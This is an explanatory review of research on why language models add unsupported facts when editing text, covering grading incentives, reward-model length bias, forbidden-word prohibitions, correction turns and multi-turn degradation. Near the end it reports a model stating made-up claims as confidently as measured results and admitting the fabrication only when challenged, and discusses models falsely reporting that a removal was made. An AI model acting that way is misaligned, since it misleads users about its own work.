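| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than correct ones in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated in each question how much credit abstaining would earn, the safeguard improved every model's score.

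Stating the rule also helped models without the safeguard. With one point off for each error, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They responded to the stated penalty for guessing, but not enough, and would have done better by never answering.

These experiments compare finished models and don't show that the grading made them guess. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, acknowledges in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but says they encourage guessing. Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

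*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the incentive more directly by changing the reward during training. Giving models some credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced their wrong answers, and moderate credit did not severely reduce performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that rewards affect guessing, at least on questions whose answers a program can check.

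### What raters and reward models prefer

Preference training may matter more for editing, because an edited paragraph rarely has one correct form. In this training, people or models compare two responses and choose the better one. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people choosing prefer fuller or more specific text and don't check where the details came from, this process could reward unsupported additions.

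The evidence is strongest for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that longer responses are over-represented among those raters choose, and that preference training teaches models to write longer responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds that preference models often favour length even when the extra text contains little information, and may also favour lists and jargon.

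However, the bias in the raters' choices can be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen responses were on average about three words longer than the rejected ones. A small bias can still matter if training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, but a three-word difference is weak evidence that raters want padding.

Length is also partly a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing the length bias made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) suggests why, observing that people typically rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one. This is closer to a preference for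 specific detail, though the paper offers it as a general observation, not a measurement.

For citations, the evidence from human raters points the other way. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices between pairs of answers to scientific questions. The answers all contained citations, and the human raters, who were researchers, had access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues estimated how each feature was associated with an answer's chance of being chosen, while holding the other features constant. Each figure is the change for an increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two answers:

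| Feature of the answer | Human raters | Four model judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +5.2 to +7.5 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −12.8 points for one, −2.1 for another, no clear effect for two |
| Greater length | No clear effect | Strong preference in two, negligible in one |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 points | Stronger preference in all four |

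People preferred answers that drew on more sources but cited them less often. In a second set of 169 comparisons, they also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. An invented source that appeared in both the citations and the reference list would avoid that penalty if nobody looked it up, and would count as another source.

These results give little support to the idea that human preferences teach models to add references. Huber and Niklaus explain invented references as imitation of the writer's style, which doesn't require people to prefer text with added references.

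The last row of the table is more relevant to additions in general. Both people and model judges tended to prefer the answer that had more content missing from the other. The effect was stronger for model judges, which couldn't look up the sources. A developer who uses a model to choose training examples could therefore reward extra content more than human raters would. But the measure compares the wording of the two answers and doesn't distinguish true content from invented content. The results are also associations in existing choices, so they don't show what a model trained on those choices would write.

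### From answers to edits

Applying this research to unsupported additions in edited text requires several inferences. In the argument about grading, the alternative to guessing is abstaining. The nearest equivalent in editing is leaving a sentence unchanged, which doesn't admit ignorance and may be what the user wants. A benchmark that penalises "I don't know" could teach a model to supply a missing fact when someone asks for it, but editing requests usually don't ask for new facts. The argument applies more directly to templates, where a heading such as "Motivation for training data" acts like a question.

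The argument about preferences depends on raters comparing edited texts without checking each claim against the source. This is plausible, since the two reviewers in *CLEAR* chose the better argument without checking faithfulness and preferred the model's revision 79% of the time. But Hou and colleagues studied answers to scientific questions, where relevant new information is often an improvement. People judging an edit may be less tolerant of additions, especially if they wrote the original.

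A better test would train two copies of the same model on pairs of edits. For one copy, raters would choose the edit they thought was better written. For the other, they would first reject any edit with an unsupported claim. If the first copy then added more unsupported claims when editing new documents, the raters' preferences would be a likely cause. There is partly similar evidence from code, where Zhu and colleagues obtained smaller repairs by penalizing large edits in the reward.

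### A prohibition on one word

Language models sometimes add content even when clearly told not to. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested the simplest kind of prohibition, a ban on a single word, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. After releasing the paper in January 2026, Rana found several errors in the code, reran every experiment and published a revision. The revised results show the same main pattern but change the explanation for it.

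The test set has 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious answer. They include incomplete idioms, factual questions and statements such as "The capital of France is ____". The model answered each prompt in one word, with and without an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prohibited version, or 40,000 in total, and counted how many used the forbidden word.

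The baseline probability, P0, is how likely the model is to give the forbidden word when nothing forbids it. It is the sum of the probabilities of the word's different spellings:

P0 = Σ P(s) × P(the word ends after s)

Here s stands for a version such as "Paris" or "PARIS", with or without a space before it. The second factor excludes longer words that begin with the same letters. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "PARIS" 0.02, and the word ends there 99% of the time, then P0 is 0.92 × 0.99, or about 0.91.

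Rana then fitted a curve for the probability p that an answer breaks the prohibition:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

At a baseline probability of 0.1, the value in brackets is −2.67, and p is about 6%. At 0.9, it is −0.47, and p is about 39%. The table compares the curve, calculated at the middle of each range, with the measured results:

| Baseline probability | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | Curve at the middle of the range |
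|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

The curve summarises the overall trend but doesn't show that the measured rate hardly changes between the third and fourth groups, then doubles in the last. The curve reaches 45% at a baseline probability of 1, so the 43.9% rate in the last group may mean that many of its prompts had baseline probabilities near 1.

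Even in this group, the prohibition had a large effect. Without it, the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time. Across all the prompts, about 23% of the answers broke the prohibition. The prohibition usually worked, though not reliably, whereas the paper's subtitle, "Why Negative Constraints Backfire", suggests that prohibitions make things worse.

A high baseline probability may not cause the failures by itself, because prompts with a high baseline probability also tend to leave the model without a good alternative. If a user asks for the capital of France in one word and forbids "Paris", no correct answer remains, so the model must either fail to answer the question as asked or violate the prohibition.

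### Weak suppression

Rana also examined why the same instruction worked for some prompts and failed for others. Suppression is the amount by which the prohibition lowers the forbidden word's probability:

suppression = P0 − P1

P1 is the word's probability when the prompt includes the prohibition. The prohibition lowered the word's probability less in failures than in successes. The first version of the paper gave average drops of 5.2 percentage points in failures and 22.8 in successes, but those figures came from faulty code.

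Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because a word that remains probable is more likely to appear. Suppose two prompts each forbid a word that starts with a probability of 0.9, and the prohibition lowers the first word to 0.2 and the second to 0.8. If the model answers each prompt many times, four fifths of the failures will come from the second prompt. The average suppression will be 0.22 among failures and 0.58 among successes, even though the model never changed. The gap therefore confirms that the prohibition affects some prompts more than others, but it doesn't explain why.

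Rana looked for an explanation inside the model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, update an internal state in turn. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier words, including the prohibition, and a feed-forward network then processes the state at the current position. After the last layer, the model turns the state into a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities.

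The forbidden word gains most of its probability late in this process, so Rana measured how much each part of the last layer added to the word's raw score. This comparison used only the prompts with a baseline probability of at least 0.8:

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (465) | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Failure (438) | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

Whether or not the model obeyed the prohibition, attention lowered the forbidden word's score and the feed-forward network raised it much more. In failures, attention lowered it less and the feed-forward network raised it even more. Together, these differences added 3.17 to the score, mostly from the feed-forward network. If all other words' scores stayed the same, that would multiply the forbidden word's odds by about 24. But the other scores also change, so these numbers can't be read directly as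 probabilities.

The first version reported that attention suppressed the forbidden word more strongly in failures than in successes, but that the feed-forward network outweighed this effect. In the revision, attention suppresses the word less in failures, which fits the idea that the prohibition itself had less effect there.

### Swapping the model's internal states

These measurements show what accompanies a failure. To find out which layers affect the answer, Rana used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state and measures the result:

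1. Run the prompt without the prohibition and save the internal state at every layer.
2. Run the same prompt with the prohibition.
3. At one layer, replace the state with the saved one, then let the remaining layers finish.
4. Measure how much the forbidden word's probability changes, and repeat from an unmodified state for the next layer.

If a layer's state already contains the prohibition's effect, replacing that state should remove the effect and make the forbidden word more probable. The revised test used 250 prompts, 50 from each of the five ranges of baseline probability.

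Replacing the state at any of the first 18 layers changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01, probably because later layers can still use the prohibition in the prompt. When the prohibition succeeded, replacing the state at one of the last two layers raised the probability by 0.24 to 0.38, so by then the state contained much of the prohibition's effect.

In failures, the same replacement lowered the probability by 0.11 to 0.14, so on average the forbidden word was more likely with the state that included the prohibition than with the state that didn't. The choice of prompts probably exaggerates this effect, so the result may not mean that the prohibition usually backfires in failures. Prompts with a low baseline probability make up a larger share of the failures in this balanced sample than in the full set. If the model would seldom have used the word anyway, a failure is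 more likely to mean that the instruction made the word more probable.

In the first version, by contrast, replacing the state at an early layer lowered the probability by 0.10 or more, and the effect changed direction at layer 23. But the program had reused a saved state that earlier replacements had already altered. The revised results still support a role for the late layers, but not that sudden reversal.

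### Whether naming the word puts it in the answer

Naming a forbidden word in a prompt might make a model more likely to use it, much as telling someone not to think about an elephant makes them think about one. Researchers call this priming. In the first version, Rana attributed 87.5% of the failures to priming and advised users not to name the forbidden word.

That count used a very broad definition, which included any failure where the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not", or where the prohibition raised the word's probability. Rana hadn't checked how many successes also met the definition, so the 87.5% didn't establish that priming was more common in failures than in successes. The attention measurements offered little support. Even on the prompts with the highest baseline probabilities, the forbidden word's share of attention was nearly the same in failures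 (0.205) and successes (0.200).

According to the revision, the prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Priming therefore seems to occur, but it can't be the main cause of failure, because in the other 73% of failures the word was no more probable with the prohibition than without it. Typically, a failed prohibition lowers the word's probability, but not enough to keep the word out.

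Rana's first version suggested banning a category, such as all cities, instead of a named word, but left the comparison between the two for later research. The revised figures weaken the case for this advice. Leaving out the name could help in cases of priming, but in other cases it could make the instruction less clear and less effective.

### Five forbidden words in a game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using any of the five related words on the card. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave 194 Italian cards to two open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and compared several ways of keeping the forbidden words out:

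- **A prohibition in the prompt** listed the forbidden words and also excluded words with the same root.
- **Blocking in advance** gave every token that matched the start of a forbidden word's stem, or was itself the start of one, a probability of zero.
- **Blocking during writing** let the model finish each word, then made it go back and choose again if the word was forbidden.
- **Altering internal representations** pushed the model's internal state away from patterns associated with the forbidden words, without mentioning them in the prompt.

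The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Altered representations | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

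Listing the forbidden words in the prompt cut the share of Gemma's descriptions that used at least one of them from 52.1%, with no prohibition, to 2.6%. Gemma is smaller than the model Rana tested and had five words to avoid instead of one, yet it complied more often, probably because a 30-word description leaves many ways around a forbidden word, while a one-word answer may leave none. Candussio and colleagues also had the models choose the most probable token every time, so a forbidden word that still had a small probability never appeared by chance, whereas in Rana's samples it could.

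Blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the word to be guessed, which the prompt hadn't told the models to avoid. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 17.5% of descriptions under either kind of blocking, compared with 3.1% when the prohibition was only in the prompt.

Blocking words in advance could also remove harmless ones. One card's forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation that contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"). The program blocked 2,171 tokens for that card, including ordinary prepositions and articles.

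Altering the internal representations was much less reliable. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal state into simpler features, to find the feature most active for each forbidden word. Steering the model away from these features made it use the words less, but 44.83% of the descriptions the researchers inspected switched out of Italian. One described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin. Suppressing a feature that responds to a word may affect more than that word.

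The gain from reasoning may be smaller than it looks. Allowing gpt-oss-20b to reason before it answered raised compliance with the prompt from 72.2% to 97.4%, but the researchers applied a repetition penalty only when the model reasoned, to stop it from repeating itself. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less probable. Common software also counts tokens in the prompt, which here included the forbidden words, so the penalty itself may have made the model less likely to use them. A fair comparison would use the same penalty in both conditions.

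Obeying the prohibition didn't guarantee a useful description. Human players guessed the word from 23.44% of the descriptions written under a prohibition in the prompt, 31.03% of those from altered representations and 38.10% of those from blocking. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a prohibition in the prompt makes models too cautious and their descriptions vaguer. People guessed 85% to 95% of the words from descriptions written by other people, so the models had difficulty with the game as well as with the prohibition.

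### From a forbidden word to all new claims

A prohibition such as "do not add new facts" differs from these tests in ways that could make it easier or harder to follow. An editing model can always comply by leaving the sentence unchanged. Rana's model often had no acceptable alternative, so its 44% failure rate on the hardest prompts is a poor estimate of how often an editing model would break a prohibition. That figure also comes from one small model answering in single words.

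On the other hand, a forbidden word is easy to recognise, whereas a model told to avoid all new claims has to judge at every point whether it is rewording the source document or going beyond it. Claude Haiku, for example, may have added the claim about production costs while trying to reword "lingering tension". This kind of failure could happen even if the prohibition strongly suppressed everything the model recognised as new. Neither the forbidden-word experiment nor the Taboo study can detect it, because their forbidden words were on a list.

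Small risks add up over a long document. If a prohibition reduced the chance of an unsupported addition to 2% per sentence, and the sentences were independent, about a third of 20-sentence documents would still contain at least one.

Priming is less of a concern when the prohibition names nothing specific. "Add no new facts" doesn't mention the 40% or the author visits, so it can't prime the model to add them. A narrower instruction such as "do not add percentages" might prime the model to add percentages, but the Taboo results suggest that naming what to avoid usually does more good than harm.

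Some prohibitions without a named target have worked very well. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, an instruction to answer only from the reference text nearly eliminated unsupported claims about missing information. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate from 0% to 100%. But all 100 test questions lacked the evidence needed for an answer, so always abstaining would have earned a perfect score. An editing model, by contrast, has to keep writing while it avoids additions.

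Baseline probability probably applies to editing too, but more loosely. It would be the combined probability of every continuation that the source document doesn't support, rather than the probability of one word. It would change from sentence to sentence, and would probably be higher where a detail usually follows, such as after "attendance rose". If Rana's pattern holds, a prohibition would fail most often in those places. Researchers could test this by having a model continue the same sentence many times with and without the prohibition and counting the unsupported details in each set.

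Blocking carries over to editing only for things a program can list. It could stop a model from writing any number the source document doesn't contain. But when the Taboo models couldn't use one word, they found another way to express the idea. An editing model that couldn't write "by 40%" might write "sharply" instead, which is just as unsupported and harder for a program to catch.

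## Repeating the instruction and correcting the model

When a prohibition fails, most users repeat it. They might state the instruction twice in one prompt, start a new conversation with the original text, or send a correction turn, a later message that tells the model to undo or avoid something it has just done. People call all three "repeating the prompt", but only the correction turn leaves the faulty edit in the conversation, where the model can copy it.

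### Stating everything twice in one prompt

When a language model processes a token in a prompt, it can use only the tokens that came before it. If a user pastes a document and then asks a question, the model processes the document before it reaches the question. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tried pasting the entire prompt twice, so that the model had already processed the whole request when it reached the second copy.

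In February and March 2025, a study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice and ran in two versions, with the question before or after the options, which made 70 comparisons. When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 47 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. The threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance would produce only about seven significant differences in 70 tests, and some of those would be for the worse. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long didn't help, so the extra length didn't cause the improvement.

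When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the benefit almost disappeared, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, so they may already get the benefit of a second copy.

The benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics and two artificial tasks with lists. None involved editing or contained a prohibition. In one of the list tasks, the model had to give the 25th of 50 names, and repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%. Some edits also require finding an item by its position, such as "remove the third sentence", so repetition may help with those. It may not help a model decide whether "has shown" goes beyond "suggests", because that depends on comparing meanings.

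Users are more likely to repeat the rule than the whole document. The closest evidence comes from *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024), which found that repeating only the question in prompts for three question-answering datasets neither improved nor reduced performance. Repeating "add no facts or figures" may therefore do little, though repeating a prohibition could have a different effect from repeating a question.

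### One instruction spread over several messages

The best-known study of longer conversations is Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 single-message instructions into pieces. One instruction asked how long Jay would need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. They split it into five pieces: one asking how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and four stating that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

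GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours instead of the correct five. That wrong answer is still in the conversation when the model receives the last piece.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. Scores in the split conversations were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than with the original instruction, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. Scores fell this much even though models could make several attempts and a conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

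Splitting the instruction made the models much less consistent. Their best runs on each instruction scored 16% lower, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Splitting it across just two messages was enough to cause the problem in both models tested on this point. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, made assumptions about missing details, and relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts, which made later answers longer.

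Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and the average loss shrank only to 33%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and GPT-4o lost 0.193.

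These losses aren't an estimate of how often a correction turn fails, because in a typical editing conversation the user supplies the whole document and the rule at the start, so the model has no missing facts to guess. Laban and colleagues also tested a translation task, in which each message added two sentences to a German document, and found no loss. The model could translate each pair of sentences separately, and much editing can also be done in separate parts. The study's most relevant result for editing comes from the tests in which the simulated user repeated everything.

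### How much restating recovers

With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of restatement. In one, each new message repeated all the pieces revealed so far. In the other, the conversation ran as before, and a final message then restated everything. The scores are averages over four of the tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
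| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One new piece per message, then everything restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final restatement recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52% of GPT-4o's. Repeating the earlier pieces in every message recovered only 31% and 18%.

Comparing the second and last rows separates the two effects of a correction turn fairly well. In both, the latest message contains all the pieces, but in the last row the model also has the earlier conversation, including its own failed answers. Restating everything added 16 to 18 points, and the same list of pieces in a new conversation scored another 14 to 18 points higher. The old conversation therefore lowered scores by about as much as the restatement raised them.

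Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the loss comes from the model misunderstanding what the user wants, rather than from a lack of ability. The table fits the claim that the models don't lack ability, since the same models did well when given everything in one message. But misunderstanding alone doesn't easily explain why a complete restatement worked so much less well at the end of an old conversation.

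### Removing the model's earlier replies

A more direct test keeps the user's messages and changes only the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

In one conversation, the user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another such method. The model kept a setting that suited UMAP but caused a bug in the t-SNE version, which it wrote correctly when the earlier code was not in the conversation. In another conversation, the model repeated a false statement about a novel from its previous reply.

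A judge model checked 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written to continue such conversations, and found material wrongly carried over from earlier replies in 104 of them, or 14.3%. In 39 of these, the most common kind, GPT-5.2 followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. Another 27 repeated a false claim. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found the problem in any of the 96 cases they retested.

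Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in the conversation. Some cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original replies in place. The experiment still rules out the length of the conversation as the main cause.

Li and colleagues measured the final results instead. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its last answer again. Of 595 failed conversations on tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 (50.9%) then succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded (14.7%) failed. Filler as long as the original replies gave almost the same average improvement.

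Removing the replies helped on tasks that required the model to call other software but hurt on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier code contained useful work. Some reversals were probably due to chance. When the researchers retested 60 of the strongest effects from replacing a single reply, only 43 had the same direction in all three runs.

If editing works in the same way, starting again makes sense after a failed edit, but not routinely. An earlier edit may contain many improvements that the user wants to keep, and some corrections make no sense without it. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues print, a user asked ChatGPT to add citations and references to a text, then made two complaints that can't be understood without the list of references: "The second one is not working" and later "This reference is also not good."

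None of these experiments includes a correction of an edit. A suitable experiment would start with edits that broke a prohibition, then vary whether the next message restates the prohibition and whether the faulty edit stays in the conversation or is replaced by the original text. Comparing the number of unsupported additions across the four conditions would show how much each factor matters.

### Doctors who edited by instruction

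In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) observed people giving a model repeated editing instructions. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some of GPT-4o's drafts by hand, and changed other drafts only by typing instructions to GPT-4o. The tool marked additions in green and deletions in red, and let the surgeons return to earlier versions.

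When the doctors edited by giving the tool instructions, they changed 51 of the 144 drafts, using 134 instructions. Two answers took seven instructions each. The researchers found five cases in which the tool did not follow the instruction. In one, a doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it deleted the second. In another, it was supposed to remove the text "from eating onwards" but also removed two other sentences.

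Another doctor asked the tool to remove the second and fourth sentences, but it removed only the second. The old fourth sentence was now the third, so he asked the tool to remove the third, and it did. If he had repeated his original instruction, the tool could have deleted two sentences he wanted to keep. A correction applies to the latest version of the text, so an earlier instruction may no longer be right.

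If each of the five failures involved one instruction, about 4% of the 134 instructions failed. This rate is weak evidence about prohibitions, because the reported failures were wrong or missing deletions in short answers, not unsupported additions. The coloured markings also made the failures easy to see. The doctors recovered by giving a more explicit instruction, going back to the previous version or typing "undo". Typing "undo" worked because the tool kept the conversation history. Earlier text in the history can cause copying, but it also lets a model restore what it deleted.

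Answers that the doctors changed by instruction took 85 seconds on average, compared with 52 seconds for answers they wrote from scratch. The doctors also left in some advice they disagreed with. One kept "1 week" in a draft because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have told the patient two weeks. A user who is satisfied with most of an edit might keep a plausible addition for the same reason.

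### When the model writes its own corrections

Sometimes the corrections come from the model itself. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models go through three rounds of criticising a paragraph as a peer reviewer would and then revising it to answer the criticism. The 77 paragraphs came from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. Every revision prompt forbade new results, numbers, analyses and citations.

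The researchers had another model count sentences that restricted or questioned a claim without support in the original paragraph, such as a warning that the gains "do not by themselves establish" some conclusion. These are unsupported additions, even if a careful scientist would agree with them. The table gives the number per 100 words:

| Model | Review and revise, round 1 | Review and revise, round 3 | Polish only, round 1 | Polish only, round 3 |
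|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.87 | 1.67 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Repeating a rule, even three times, won't keep out material the rule doesn't cover. The prohibition here covered new numbers and citations, but these sentences added new doubts, and asking a model to answer a critical review practically encourages it to raise doubts.

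The review was also a source for the revision. Once a model had written that a paragraph lacked a comparison, the next prompt included an instruction to address that point. A user creates the same situation by asking a model what is wrong with a text and then saying "fix it".

### Checking a reported removal

When asked to correct an edit, a model often reports that it has made the change. It could report this and leave the addition in place, but evidence on how often this happens is hard to find. The closest case is an anecdote in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), though it concerns admitting unsupported claims rather than removing them. During work on a research paper, Claude Fable 5 made three unsupported claims, including a false description of what a program did, and stated them as confidently as the measured results. It admitted making them up only after the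 paper's author noticed inconsistencies, challenged it and had the claims checked against the source documents.

Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in conversations with unrelated text. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 apologised because "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had never written that text. The model treated the replacement text as its own, so its account of what it did earlier is weak evidence. Comparing the new version with the original is more reliable than asking the model whether it removed everything.

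### A correction in three messages

Like the original library example, this continuation is invented. It shows how these effects can combine. The user asked for better wording with no new facts or figures, but the edit added a 40% rise and a series of author visits, changed "suggests" to "has shown", and dropped the remark that nobody had asked the members.

The user notices the figure and writes, "Remove the 40%." The model does as asked and returns the same paragraph with "Attendance climbed over the next three months, thanks to a series of author visits." The user then spots the author visits and writes, "I said no new facts. Remove anything else you added." The model deletes the visits and reports that the text now contains only the original information.

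| Fault | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% rise | Present | Gone | Gone |
| The author visits | Present | Present | Gone |
| "Has shown" instead of "suggests" | Present | Present | Present |
| Missing remark about the members | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The last two faults remain because the user asked for removals. "Has shown" replaced a word, so deleting it would break the sentence, and deleting text can't restore a missing remark. To fix either fault, the model has to go back to the source document, which is now the oldest of three versions in the conversation. When the model writes the third version, "suggests" has appeared once and "has shown" twice, and the correction turn has mentioned the 40% again. These repetitions don't guarantee that the model will copy the wrong text, but they make it more likely than it was at the start.

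A fresh prompt would contain the original paragraph and a better instruction: "Improve the wording. Add no facts, figures or causes, and keep every expression of doubt." The model then has only one version to copy from, which includes "suggests" and the remark about the members but not the 40% or the author visits. The new instruction draws on the failed attempt by mentioning causes and doubt, but it doesn't quote the false claims. The automatic retries in the résumé system worked partly like this, since the program restored the original text before prompting the model again.

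Starting a new conversation removes the faulty text but doesn't by itself make another unsupported addition less likely. If a prompt leads to an unsupported addition 30% of the time, it will do so 30% of the time in a new conversation too, and at temperature 0 it may produce almost the same edit. A better instruction could lower that rate.

Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. For editing, copying the original document and writing out the rules by hand is safer, because the model's summary could include its own additions. Pasting in the latest edited version is even riskier than using the summary. Any addition left in that version becomes part of the new source document, so the model may preserve it, and it will appear supported when the output is compared with that document.

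## Long chains of edits and irrelevant documents

A document in regular use may go through dozens of edits, often in separate conversations. Each edit starts from the result of the last one, so errors can build up. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives 20 successive edits. They tested 19 models on 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python code.

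### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Checking 20 edits would normally require someone to write out the correct result of each one. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using reversible edits. One instruction changes the document, a second reverses the change, and the result should match the original. They call this pair of edits a round trip.

One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it works like this:

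1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

Suppose the ledger records $62 for food, and the model writes $26 when it creates the food file. The second session doesn't include the original ledger, so the model can't detect the error, and even a perfect merge will keep it. The next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back, starts from the wrong figure. Because every step is a fresh session, errors carry over only through the document, and the model can't copy them from its own earlier replies, as it can after a correction turn.

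Ten round trips make 20 edits. The documents are real, found online, and mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each has five to ten pairs of instructions, so most runs repeat some pairs.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each kind of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. General methods were poor substitutes for these programs. Among results of about the same length as the original, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores. Embeddings tended to miss serious errors, while edit distance penalised harmless changes.

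The benchmark covers precise reorganisation rather than polishing, because no instruction would reliably recover the original wording after a request such as "improve the writing style". A high score also doesn't show that the first edit was good, since a model that only partly splits a ledger can merge it back more easily. A judge model found that 16.7% of the edits it examined were incomplete in this way, so the scores may be slightly too high.

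### Scores after 2 and 20 edits

A score of 100 means that the program found no difference from the original:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three models lost an average of 25 points. The paper describes this as corrupting 25% of the document's content, but the loss includes deletions and its size depends on the weights in each program, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

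A test with only a few edits can miss large differences between models. After two edits, GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 91.1. After 20 edits, GPT-5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1.

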